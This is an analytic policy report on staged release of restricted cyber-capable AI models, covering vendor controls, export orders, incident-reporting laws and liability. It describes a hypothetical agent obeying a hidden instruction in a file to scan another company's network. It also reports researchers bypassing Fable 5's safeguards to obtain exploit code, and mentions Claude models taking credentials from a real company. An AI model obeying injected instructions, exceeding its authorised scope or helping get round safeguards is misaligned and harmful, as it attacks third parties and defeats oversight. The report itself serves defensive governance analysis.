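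The first rehearsal will probably reveal a key that nobody knew about, or break something unrelated that used the same account. It is much better to discover either problem before a real theft. But a rehearsal improves only the response to an alert or warning. Uber cut off its supplier promptly on 9 October, but the attackers had got in two days earlier.

### What the standards leave out about AI agents

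A company could follow all four texts and still have no clear rule for an agent that exceeds its instructions. Suppose a contractor asks an agent to test a bank's website. The agent reads a file containing an attacker's hidden instruction to scan another company's network, and it obeys. The contractor, login, laptop and hours are all approved, so the scan would pass all the usual checks on a user. Only a limit on the systems the agent can contact would stop the scan.

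In SP 800-207, NIST warned that an attacker might trick an AI agent into a task the attacker had no permission to do, and that an agent might log in with just an API key where a person would need multifactor authentication. It left open how such agents should prove their identity. But NIST was discussing software that helps run a company's own security, not a model that a contractor directs at servers.

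Under SP 800-161, a company can treat a model as a product and its maker as a supplier, which helps it decide whom to buy from. The guidance is less useful for a product that may behave differently each time someone uses it. DORA covers the lab or cloud host as a supplier of technology services, but has no specific rules for what an AI agent may do. In August 2025, NIST proposed separate sets of security controls for single agents and for groups of them.

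Each AI agent a supplier uses should have its own identity, and the log should record the job number and the person who started each action. This matters most when one agent starts several others, because the log might otherwise list thousands of actions under a single service account, with no record of who requested them. An agent should never have wider permissions than the person directing it, and a person should approve any action that could delete data or interrupt a live system. The contract should make the supplier responsible for what its agents do, as it would be for its employees. Otherwise, a testing firm whose agent attacked the wrong company could argue that it wasn't responsible because nobody at the firm had decided to do so.

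An agent can do a lot of damage before anyone reads an alert. If it acts every five seconds and a reviewer responds in 15 minutes, it will have taken 180 actions by then. The company should therefore block out-of-scope connections automatically and have people review only the doubtful cases.

### What it costs and where a small firm should start

For a large company, the main burden of these controls is staff time. If each of the bank's 30 testers sets off one false alarm a week, and each alarm takes 20 minutes to resolve, the work will take ten hours a week, or about a quarter of one person's job. Linking job forms to network controls might take an engineer several months the first time. Much of this work would also protect the bank's other systems, so the bank shouldn't count all of that time against the model.

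A small firm should first ask whether it needs direct access. If it wants its own software checked once a year, it can buy a managed service and have no logins to protect, but it must trust the provider with its code.

A company that does need access should choose carefully which account it applies from. On an Anthropic Team plan, a designer or bookkeeper on a temporary contract would get the looser safeguards along with the security staff. The company could avoid this by opening a second account for its security work and applying from that one.

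Next, it should buy two hardware keys for each of its five employees and its one contractor, which would cost about $600 at around $50 per key. The owner can then list who has access, remove anyone who doesn't need it and set an end date for the contractor's access. This should take less than a day. The firm should also set a spending limit and send alerts about new devices to two people's phones, since one of them may be the person misusing the account.

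After that, the firm should practise cutting off the contractor's access, which takes about an hour. Round-the-clock monitoring and formal supplier audits can wait, because a small firm would struggle to pay for them. A rule that blocks every connection outside the job's approved list works without anyone watching, so it is probably more useful to such a firm than a sophisticated alert that nobody reads until after the weekend.

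## How many organisations should get access, and when

Each additional organisation with access to a restricted model can find and fix flaws that nobody else is looking for, but it also adds staff, contractors and suppliers through whom the model can leak.

Anthropic admitted roughly 150 organisations in June 2026. With ten users each, they would add 0.75 expected leaks a year at the illustrative rate used earlier of one leak per 2,000 users per year. Another organisation of the same size would add as much risk as each of these but probably less defence, because Anthropic started with companies whose software nearly everyone uses. Fixing the Linux kernel protects millions of machines, far more than fixing one regional bank's payment page. This is a reason to keep the list short. But the harm from a leak falls over time, since a stolen login is of little use to an attacker once anyone can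 download an equally capable model. A lab that waits too long to widen access withholds from defenders a capability that attackers already have.

### Four release policies

The argument for giving access to only a small group of critical firms is that their fixes reach many people. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most of the organisations the company added in June, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. If those organisations repair their products, everyone who installs the update benefits without needing access to the model. A small group also means fewer logins to monitor. But those firms are unlikely to examine software made specifically for one hospital or town council.

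OpenAI has argued for wide access for verified defenders, partly because there is more work to do after a flaw is found. Before a patch is ready, a network company can block the traffic an attack would use, a monitoring firm can watch for attempts, and a firm that checks code libraries can keep the flawed version out of new products. OpenAI expects to broaden access as it gets better at verifying users, limiting what they may do and spotting misuse. Anthropic accepts much of this, and said in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. At the same illustrative leak rate, 200,000 users would leak about 100 logins a year. Wide access therefore works only if the provider notices stolen logins quickly, or if most users get a version that refuses the most dangerous work.

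If a developer releases a model to everyone, with safeguards, it doesn't have to decide who counts as a defender. A volunteer who maintains a small library gets the model on the same day as a bank, and attackers have little reason to steal a login that anyone can buy. Public models are already useful for defence. In the three weeks after Claude Security's launch, customers used the public Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws, according to Anthropic.

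Safeguards also stop work that defenders need. On 2 June, Anthropic said that it did not have safeguards robust enough for a general release of a model like Mythos, and that it knew of no other developer that did. A week later it released Fable 5, which addressed this by blocking dual-use cyber work.

The best argument for open weights, which anyone can download and run, is that users don't have to depend on a provider. No provider holds records of the user's unfixed flaws, and no provider or government can switch the model off. Organisations outside the US had reason to value this in June, when an American export order made Anthropic withdraw Mythos 5. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* adds that users can adapt open-weight models to specific tasks and that some safety research requires the weights. These models can also be cheap. A long simulated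 attack cost AISI about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and an estimated $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2, which was somewhat less capable at such attacks.

Attackers get all these advantages too, and the developer can't recall their copies. A developer that chooses any of the other three policies can still tighten access if that choice turns out to be wrong.

### How the circle widened

Anthropic has moved from the first policy towards a mixture of the second and third.

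| Date in 2026 | Who gained access | What they could use |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | About 50 organisations | Mythos Preview, directly |
| 2 June | About 150 more, in over 15 countries | Mythos Preview, directly |
| 9 June | The public | Fable 5, with dual-use cyber work blocked |
| 21 August | Companies on Claude Enterprise plans | Findings and suggested patches from Mythos 5 |
| 6 October | Organisations and individuals who qualify | Mythos 5.1, with safeguards that depend on the tier |

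The June group added power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, which the first group had barely covered. In August, Anthropic began working with security companies to build Mythos 5 into their products, which reach many more organisations.

Anthropic justified the October step partly with a test of 50 cyber tasks on Claude Opus 5.5 (The Hacker News, *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams*, 2026). The public safeguards blocked every task at the first prompt, and the Defense tier's safeguards blocked 46. The Red Team tier's safeguards blocked none, and the model completed 34 tasks, as many as with no safeguards. Anthropic said its evaluations gave it confidence that it could widen access safely. That confidence is reasonable for Defense Access. For Red Team Access, the result shows only that approved users can work without interruption, so safety depends on vetting,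 login security and monitoring.

### What the early group found and fixed

By 22 May, about six weeks after the launch, the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which runs a large internet network, found 2,000 flaws in its own systems, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two Firefox versions earlier. In October, Anthropic reported that partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws of all severities between April and July. Only some partners had answered its survey, and Anthropic expected the true impact to be at least five times higher.

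Anthropic said in May that the bottleneck was now verifying, disclosing and patching flaws. When its scans of open-source software find a flaw, a reviewer has to reproduce it, rate its severity again, check whether a fix already exists and write a report. The maintainer, often a volunteer, then has to design a patch, and users have to install it.

By May, Mythos Preview had flagged 6,202 apparently serious flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects. Reviewers had checked 1,752 of them and confirmed that 1,587 were real and 1,094 were serious. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. Patching a serious flaw took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

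The backlog then grew. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports an analysis by Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data. By 2 November, Anthropic had counted 37,966 findings from its open-source scans, of which Garrity found only 217 marked as fixed, or about 0.6%. That percentage is misleading because Anthropic (2026) defines these findings as candidates, meaning every suspected flaw before anyone has checked it. Maintainers had received reports of about 5,080 distinct flaws, and the 217 fixes are about 4% of those.

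Even 4% may be too low. Garrity (2026) points out in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that in September, Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 flaws as patched, while its ledger, the public list of individual findings, marked only 202 as fixed. The ledger also leaves out partners' own products. Mozilla made 271 fixes in one version of Firefox, more than the ledger's total.

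But between September and November, the ledger gained 4,613 findings and only 15 fixes. At that pace, maintainers would need more than 50 years to deal with the reports they already have. Missing records surely explain part of this gap, and many reports may still have been within the usual 90 days for a fix. Even so, this is a poor result for a programme meant to get flaws fixed before attackers find them.

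Some reports also waste maintainers' time. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool cURL, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had examined by early November, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were confirmed as low severity. Garrity found that, among findings rated by both Claude and a maintainer, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Anthropic claims that 94.2% of reviewed findings are real, but that figure includes duplicates and flaws that a maintainer decides not to fix.

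More finders can therefore help a company that repairs its own code but burden a volunteer project that already has too many reports. This difference matters more than the total number of organisations with access.

### How long the head start lasted

The head start from staged release is useful only if it lasts long enough for defenders to fix things. On 2 June, Anthropic predicted that within 6 to 12 months (December 2026 to June 2027), many other AI companies would have models comparable to Mythos and could release them without safeguards against misuse.

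Anthropic's lead over its closest competitor was a matter of weeks. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in late April, about two weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* compares them on The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three. By July, four publicly released closed models had completed it, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint assessment by AISI and its American counterpart. The testers had turned off filters that the public versions keep on, so an attacker couldn't simply buy the same capability.

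In July, AISI estimated that open-weight models trailed the best closed models by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. It warned that the estimate didn't show whether open-weight models would soon repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made.

Kimi K3, which China's Moonshot AI released in July, completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts. It was much worse at writing exploits. When tested on 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, it never managed to run code of the attacker's choice, while the best models did so on an average of 20.

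The next version nearly closed this gap for attacks on networks. On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Moonshot's new model, whose weights came out in November, matched Anthropic's June model on three new simulated networks. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) gives the scores. On a small corporate network, Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close. Kimi refused nothing, and each of its successful attacks cost about $42.

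Ten attempts are too few to say whether Kimi K3.1 Pro or Mythos 5 is better, and the simulated networks had no active defenders. Neither model completed the hardest network, though OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has. Matching results on these networks also don't establish that Kimi K3.1 Pro can write new exploits as well as Mythos 5.

Anthropic's forecast therefore looks slightly too slow for the case that most worried the company. A model of this kind, without effective safeguards, was available to everyone about five months after the forecast and seven months after the launch of Mythos Preview. It is less clear that "many" companies have one, and the forecast period has about six months left.

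Organisations that joined in April had about seven months before the Kimi weights came out, those that joined in June had about five, and those that joined in October had a few weeks. If Anthropic reported a flaw in mid-September, the maintainer's 90 days would have ended in mid-December, after the weights came out. Newer restricted models give defenders a fresh lead, but probably not a long one. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to reach the level of today's best closed models in 2027.

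### Who had to wait

A small company outside the circle benefited from the start because it runs browsers and operating systems that the partners were fixing. It had to use public models on its own code or wait for access. Security firms outside the circle also had to compete with members such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which could find out months earlier what the model was capable of.

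Many open-source maintainers received the model's findings without having access to the model. In October, Anthropic launched a scanner that lets them request a scan of their project and sort through the results themselves. It had initially committed up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. In August, it added a $35 million open-source fund, also in credits. Credits can help maintainers write and test patches, but they don't pay anyone to review those patches, and the shortage is in reviewers' time.

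Foreign public bodies had to wait too. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was not among the first partners. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament called for ENISA to get access. According to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, Anthropic declined an invitation to discuss Mythos with members of the Parliament, citing short notice, while OpenAI offered the European Commission access to its own new model.

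Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on 1 June that ENISA would join Project Glasswing, but at that point ENISA had only an offer. Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* reports that an ENISA official confirmed the agency had no active access yet, and the EU first had to arrange a secure way to use the model. The US export order then interrupted this plan. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that when the US lifted the order on 30 June, Mythos 5 became available again only to approved US organisations.

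On 10 September, the Commission confirmed that ENISA had Mythos 5 and was testing it. That was five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and more than three months after the offer. By then Anthropic also had a newer restricted model, Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not receive.

Anthropic was not responsible for the whole delay, because it had to obey an export order and had good reason to insist on a secure set-up. But ENISA already had OpenAI's restricted GPT-5.6-Cyber (Newman, 2026, *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*), and got GPT-6 Astra about a week after that model's release (The Next Web, *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*). A lab could shorten the wait by agreeing on security terms with foreign agencies before it has a model to give them. The Commission and ENISA are planning a secure testing platform, due by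 the end of 2026, which should make that easier.

### Secrecy among the partners

Organisations without access depended on warnings from those with it, but the terms of access restricted such warnings until May. An Anthropic spokesperson said partners had asked for confidentiality at the outset, according to ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws*. Babu reported for Reuters that the partners were worried attackers would target them. This was a sensible worry, given how many unfixed flaws they were finding.

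But keeping a flaw secret doesn't stop someone else from finding it. Garrity counted 18 flaws in the ledger that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, so other people had probably found at least some of them independently, and an attacker could too. If a thief stole one partner's list, other companies with the same flaws would have had no warning. Under the early arrangement, partners passed findings to Anthropic rather than to other defenders, which made one busy company responsible for passing them on.

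Under the revised terms, partners may share information with other companies' security teams, industry bodies, regulators, open-source maintainers, the press and the public. They must still follow responsible disclosure norms, such as allowing time for a patch.

The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* argues that the new rules expand insiders' advantage because insiders still see everything first. That seems too harsh, since a warning gives an outsider information it didn't have. But partners choose whom to warn, so a small firm that knows nobody in the programme may hear last.

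### What to measure before widening access

Before a lab admits more organisations, it should know how many flaws its current partners have fixed. The 129,000 figure counts verified flaws, whether or not they have been fixed. A better measure would be the share of serious flaws that each partner fixes within 90 days, along with the share of users who have installed the fix. If the partners fix most of what they find, the lab has good reason to add similar companies. For open-source projects, maintainers should judge which reports were real and serious. If their backlog keeps growing, the lab should slow its reports or pay for help.

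A lab that gives many verified defenders access also needs to detect stolen logins quickly. It could test this by giving a red team a working login, with the partner's consent, and timing how long the lab and the partner take to notice. In April, outsiders reportedly used Mythos Preview for two weeks. If the red team could also work unnoticed for days, adding thousands of users would be hard to justify.

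For general release, the lab needs to know how often its safeguards stop attackers and how often they stop honest defenders. Blocking all 50 tasks at the first prompt is encouraging evidence that they stop attackers, though the lab should also count how often skilled testers get past the filters after weeks of trying. That result doesn't show how often the safeguards stop defenders. The lab could measure this by running a fixed set of ordinary defensive jobs, such as checking whether a patch works, and counting the refusals.

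Every few months, the lab should also compare each restricted model with the best model that anyone can download, testing them on simulated networks and exploit writing. Once the two perform equally, restricting the lab's model does little to slow attackers, and the lab should drop most of the restrictions. Downloadable models may already match Mythos 5 at attacking networks, but the lab should compare them on exploit writing before dropping its restrictions. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on the network where Kimi K3.1 Pro failed, which suggests that downloadable models don't yet match the newest closed models.

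Publishing the weights needs stronger evidence because a lab can't undo it. AISI's tests on undefended networks are not enough. The lab would need to show that its model rarely succeeds against networks with current patches and active defenders, or that it adds little to what open-weight models can already do.

Someone other than the lab should count these results, because the lab has a commercial interest in them and Anthropic's dashboard and ledger have differed by a factor of two even on the number of fixes. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might eventually be the best home for large security projects of this kind. Checking these figures would be a small first task for that body.

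## What governments decide and what must be reported

A lab can refuse an applicant or close an account, a cloud host can do the same on its own platform, and a company's administrators decide which of its people get a login. In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic withdraw two models, which cut off users whom the lab, the cloud host and their own company had all approved. The government has since helped choose early users of some new models. But no American AI law in force in April appears to have required anyone to report the outsiders' use of Claude Mythos Preview.

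### The voluntary framework

President Trump's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, signed on 2 June 2026, gave federal agencies 60 days to create a secret test of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which developers can ask whether a model still in development is covered. Developers can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and can work with the government to choose those partners. Under section 3(c), none of this authorises a mandatory licence.

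Early government access adds another group of people who could leak a model. The order provides for rules on cybersecurity and insider risk. But agencies also employ contractors, and Peter Williams stole exploits from a company that supplied the government.

The agencies finished the framework in early August, but the White House did not publish it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) points out that the order classifies the test and its threshold, but not the framework. Forlini (2026) reported that only companies that might take part would see the details. The non-profit Protect Democracy sued for the details on 1 September, as *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes. The framework was still secret in mid-October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). A company that wants early access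 therefore can't find out what would make it a trusted partner.

### The directive of 12 June

Ten days after the order, and three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter. It arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and required an export licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees in the United States, could use either model. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) says the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

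News reports differ on whether Lutnick gave a reason. A Bloomberg story in News Times (2026) says he gave no basis for the restrictions. A Reuters story in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), says he cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. Both reports could be right if he named a risk without giving evidence for it.

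A report from Amazon seems to have prompted the decision. Amazon's researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify several software flaws. Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export-control bureau, later told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). He would not confirm or deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House.

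Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) argued that the bypass was narrow and had revealed only minor, previously known flaws. The company said that if every lab had to withdraw a model over such a finding, new releases would essentially stop. But it said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

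Anthropic's later tests support its account of the bypass. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tried could reproduce the exploit demonstration, including the small and much older Claude Haiku 4.5. More than 80 security executives and experts also asked the government to lift the restrictions.

The Amazon report was an even weaker reason to withdraw Mythos 5. That model already ran without the filters the researchers had bypassed, and only vetted defenders had it. After April, the government could reasonably have feared that a foreign spy service would steal a defender's login, but a nationality rule is a poor safeguard against that. A thief using an American employee's login would appear to be American, and the rule would also cut off legitimate users such as a Canadian engineer at an approved bank.

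### How access came back

The government restored access to Mythos first. On 26 June Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. He kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The exemption mentioned employees but not contractors, so on a literal reading, a foreign freelancer working for an approved bank would still have needed a licence.

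On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and access to Fable returned the next day. Spencer Fane lists three commitments that Anthropic made in exchange: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for releases, and to report malicious activity to the government. Commerce can bring the controls back if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. Spencer Fane notes that the letter contains no criteria for doing so and no provision for a hearing or appeal.

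The government still had influence after the controls ended. Anthropic said that day that it was still coordinating with the government to extend Mythos 5 to its other partners, including foreign ones, though it no longer needed a licence to do so. Anthropic and the government now also review applications for Specialized Access together.

OpenAI also limited a release at the government's request, but without an export order. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, after telling officials who the partners were. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes a report that the administration gave OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch on 8 July.

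### Whether hosted access is an export

The government's power to do this again depends partly on whether hosted access to a model counts as an export, which is legally unsettled. If Anthropic sent a copy of the weights abroad, that would be much easier to call an export, but users of Fable and Mythos have only hosted access.

In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce's export-control bureau did not treat remote use of cloud software as an export, as long as no technology or source code was transferred. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that Congress is considering a bill to give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests the bureau lacks it now.

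Under the export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the US can count as exporting it to that person's home country, but only if there is a "release" of the technology. A user never sees Fable's weights or source code. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the government could reply that access still amounts to release, because someone who asks a model enough questions can train a copy on the answers. The essay argues that this is unconvincing because the rules on releases to foreigners inside the US exclude compiled software, even though a skilled programmer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

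Lutnick also relied on a rule about military intelligence users in particular countries, but applied his order to foreigners from every country. That mismatch seems harder to defend than the definition of an export. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. The government withdrew the controls a week later, which may have left the court with little to decide.

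### What a sudden withdrawal means for a customer

A company that used Mythos 5 lost access on a Friday evening without notice. The directive was withdrawn 18 days after it was issued, so a team that depended on the model would have lost a fifth of the usual 90 days for fixing a reported flaw. It might also have been unable to check the findings it already had or test the patches. Foreign partners could wait much longer, as the EU's cybersecurity agency did.

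Spencer Fane advises companies to say in their contracts what happens if a government order makes a model unavailable. The small credits that providers usually give for an outage are inadequate for an 18-day interruption, which may still be too short to justify ending the contract. The firm suggests remedies that grow with the length of the interruption, help with moving to another model, and a clause requiring the provider to warn customers of any threatened export order. Anthropic had 90 minutes to act, so it could have given very little warning.

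The 30-day government review could also delay new capabilities for companies that rely on them, according to Hayes, Jolson and colleagues in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*.

Suddenly losing access to a model can also lead a company to take risks with suppliers. If a security team has to replace a model over a weekend, it may hand its code to a new provider without checking that provider's contractors, or leave a permanent key in a script because it has no time to set up anything better. The company should approve a second model in advance, run a small job on it every few months, and keep its test scripts and findings in a form that either model can use. The second model should come from a different lab, since the order covered both of Anthropic's newest models but not GPT-5.5.

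### Is this licensing?

The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argued on 26 June that the order had in practice created an involuntary approval system. Its *What Should Be Done* (2026) cites the withdrawal of Fable and the limits on GPT-5.6 as proof. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, agrees. It accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but worries that a president could secretly give early access to political allies or hold back a rival's product. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result the worst version of a licensing regime, because the government acted after release and without agreed thresholds.

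The government denies that it licenses models. The order contains a disclaimer, and according to King & Spalding, the White House also wrote in a social media post that it was not conducting oversight of AI models, because such overreach would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation". There is also a legal reason to doubt that a licensing system exists. Just Security argues that a mandatory system would need a statute, and that courts would quickly block any attempt to run one without it.

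From 12 to 30 June, Anthropic was subject to licensing, since it had to apply before giving any foreigner access. The best evidence for the period after that is Kessler's testimony to Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the order's path. A lab can still decline to take part, but it would risk losing its product for weeks. For a customer planning its work, that is close enough to licensing, but without the safeguards that make ordinary licensing tolerable, such as published criteria, a decision deadline and an appeal.

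Publishing the criteria needn't help attackers. The government could keep the hacking tests secret but say what kinds of organisation qualify as trusted partners, what security they need and how long a decision takes.

### Would anyone have had to report the April access?

In the April case, outsiders reportedly used Mythos Preview for two weeks with the help of a contractor's permission. They are not known to have stolen the model's weights or harmed anyone.

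California's SB 53 was the only one of the three main state laws in force at the time of the April access. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines four kinds of "critical safety incident", and the April access doesn't fit any of them.

The nearest kind is unauthorised access to a model's weights that "results in death or bodily injury". The group used the model but did not access its weights, and nobody is known to have been hurt. The second kind is harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The third is loss of control of a model "causing death or bodily injury". The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, but in April people, not the model, tried to avoid detection.

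If the access had qualified, Anthropic would have had 15 days from discovery to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. An imminent risk of death or serious injury shortens the deadline to 24 hours, and the report goes to a suitable authority such as the police. The vendor would not have had to report in either case, because SB 53 applies to companies that train very large models. The law's whistleblower protections cover only employees who assess or manage the risk of such incidents, so they probably would not cover a freelancer at a testing firm.

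New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that legislators passed in 2025 came much closer to covering a case like April's. It counted "unauthorized use of a frontier model" as a safety incident if it gave clear evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Outsiders using a model that its maker considered too dangerous to release might well have met that test. But the governor reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's law, and negotiators then replaced much of it with similar wording, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. If the new definition follows California's, as it appears to, use through a contractor's login won't count as a safety incident.

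New York's 72-hour deadline is shorter, but descriptions differ on when it starts. Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, count from when a developer has "reached the determination" that an incident occurred. New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* says developers must report whenever they reasonably believe an incident has occurred. A lab could investigate for weeks before determining that one did, so reports would arrive much sooner under the second reading.

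Illinois's SB 315, a similar law, was still a bill in April. The governor signed it in July, and it takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028, it will also require large developers to have an independent audit every year. An auditor who asked for vendor account records might find a case like April's even if nobody was required to report it.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which Anthropic has signed, comes closest to requiring a report. Signatories report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office, and they have five days if their model's involvement led to "a serious cybersecurity breach", a term that includes theft of the weights. In April, a security lapse led to use of the model, rather than the model's involvement leading to a breach. Unauthorised use might still count, since theft of weights is also a breach of the lab's own security, but the EU's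 AI Act defines a serious incident by harm to people, property, rights or critical infrastructure, and there was no known harm. It is also unclear whether Anthropic had put Mythos Preview on the EU market by then.

| Text | In force in April 2026? | Who reports to whom | Deadline | Did the April access qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Yes | Developer to the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | No |
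| New York RAISE Act | No, starts 1 January 2027 | Developer to an office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Probably not, even under the new law |
| EU code of practice | Yes, for signatories | Developer to the AI Office | Five days for a serious cybersecurity breach | Probably not |

The attacks that Claude models made from Irregular's machines would not have met California's definition, since nobody died or was injured and the damage was far below $1 billion. But a model that takes credentials and user records from a real company has plausibly caused a serious cybersecurity breach under the European definition.

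All of these duties fall on the developer, and most apply only after harm has happened. That is a poor fit for stolen weights and a worse one for stolen logins, which are best dealt with before anyone uses them in an attack.

### Who is liable for a partner's contractor

If a contractor hired by an approved bank uses the restricted model to write an exploit and attacks a hospital with it, the contractor has committed a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law. The June order directs the Attorney General to prioritise such cases.

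Someone who only lends out a login, as may have happened in April, less clearly breaks that law. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people exceed their authorised access if they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, but not if they use permitted access for an improper purpose. Opening Mythos Preview might therefore have been an offence if the April contractor's permission didn't cover the model, but if it did, using the model to build websites probably wasn't. The friends are in a worse legal position because nobody with the authority to give them access had done so.

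The hospital will want compensation from someone with more money than the contractor. American employers are generally liable for what employees do as part of their jobs, but much less often for what independent contractors do or for crimes that a worker commits for private reasons. The hospital would have a better claim if it could show that the bank itself was careless, for example by leaving the contractor's account open after the project ended. Records of who had access, and why, could therefore support the bank's defense or defeat it.

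A claim against the lab would be harder. The hospital would have to persuade a court that the lab owed a duty of care to strangers, a question no American court appears to have decided. It would also have to show that a crime by someone else's contractor was foreseeable, which the lab would struggle to deny if it had publicly called its model too dangerous for general release.

Contracts mostly determine which of the companies that signed them pays. The lab can suspend the bank or sue it for breaking the terms of access, and the bank can try to recover the damages from its testing firm. If the testing firm's contract with the bank caps damages at a year's fees, the bank may owe the lab far more than it can recover. A bank should check that its testing firm's liability to the bank, and the firm's insurance, are at least as large as the bank's own liability to the lab.

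The new state laws give the hospital little direct help. Only California's Attorney General can seek penalties under SB 53, and these are capped at $1 million per violation. IRMI confirms that New York's law gives private parties no right to sue. SB 53 does leave duties under other laws in place. In New York, Berman and Oberfield write, a developer that reports an incident can qualify its liability by distinguishing what it controlled from what third parties controlled. This should make labs more willing to report, but it could also encourage them to keep vendors at a distance so they can claim to have controlled less.

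### Should vendor-side access be reportable?

The best argument for a duty to report is that those who learn of unauthorised access have good reasons to keep quiet. The vendor could lose its contract, and the lab could lose customers or provoke another export order. The public learned of the April access because one member of the group talked to a journalist. Other labs may use the same vendor, but unless they know the vendor's name, they can't check whether the same contractor has an account with them. A government office that received reports from several labs could identify a shared vendor or contractor without publishing anything.

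Anthropic already has a private version of this duty. It has promised to notify the government of significant misuse patterns, and Commerce required the company to report malicious activity to the government as a condition of lifting the controls. But the precise terms aren't public, and Anthropic's promise doesn't bind its competitors.

If Anthropic first heard of the April access from Bloomberg, a reporting duty would not have ended it any sooner, because Anthropic could not have reported access it hadn't noticed. A duty could even discourage companies from looking for incidents, because a lab with better monitoring would find more of them and appear less secure. Early reports also contain mistakes. Anthropic had weeks to prepare its account of the Irregular incidents and still had to revise it twice. Attackers would also have good reason to steal a central file of vendors with weak security.

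A broad duty would also produce many reports of false alarms. If a bank had to report every alarm, and each of its 30 testers set off one false alarm a week, it would file about 1,500 reports a year. But confirmed cases should be rare. At the illustrative leak rate used earlier, 5,000 users of the most permissive tier would produce two or three reports a year, which an agency could easily read.

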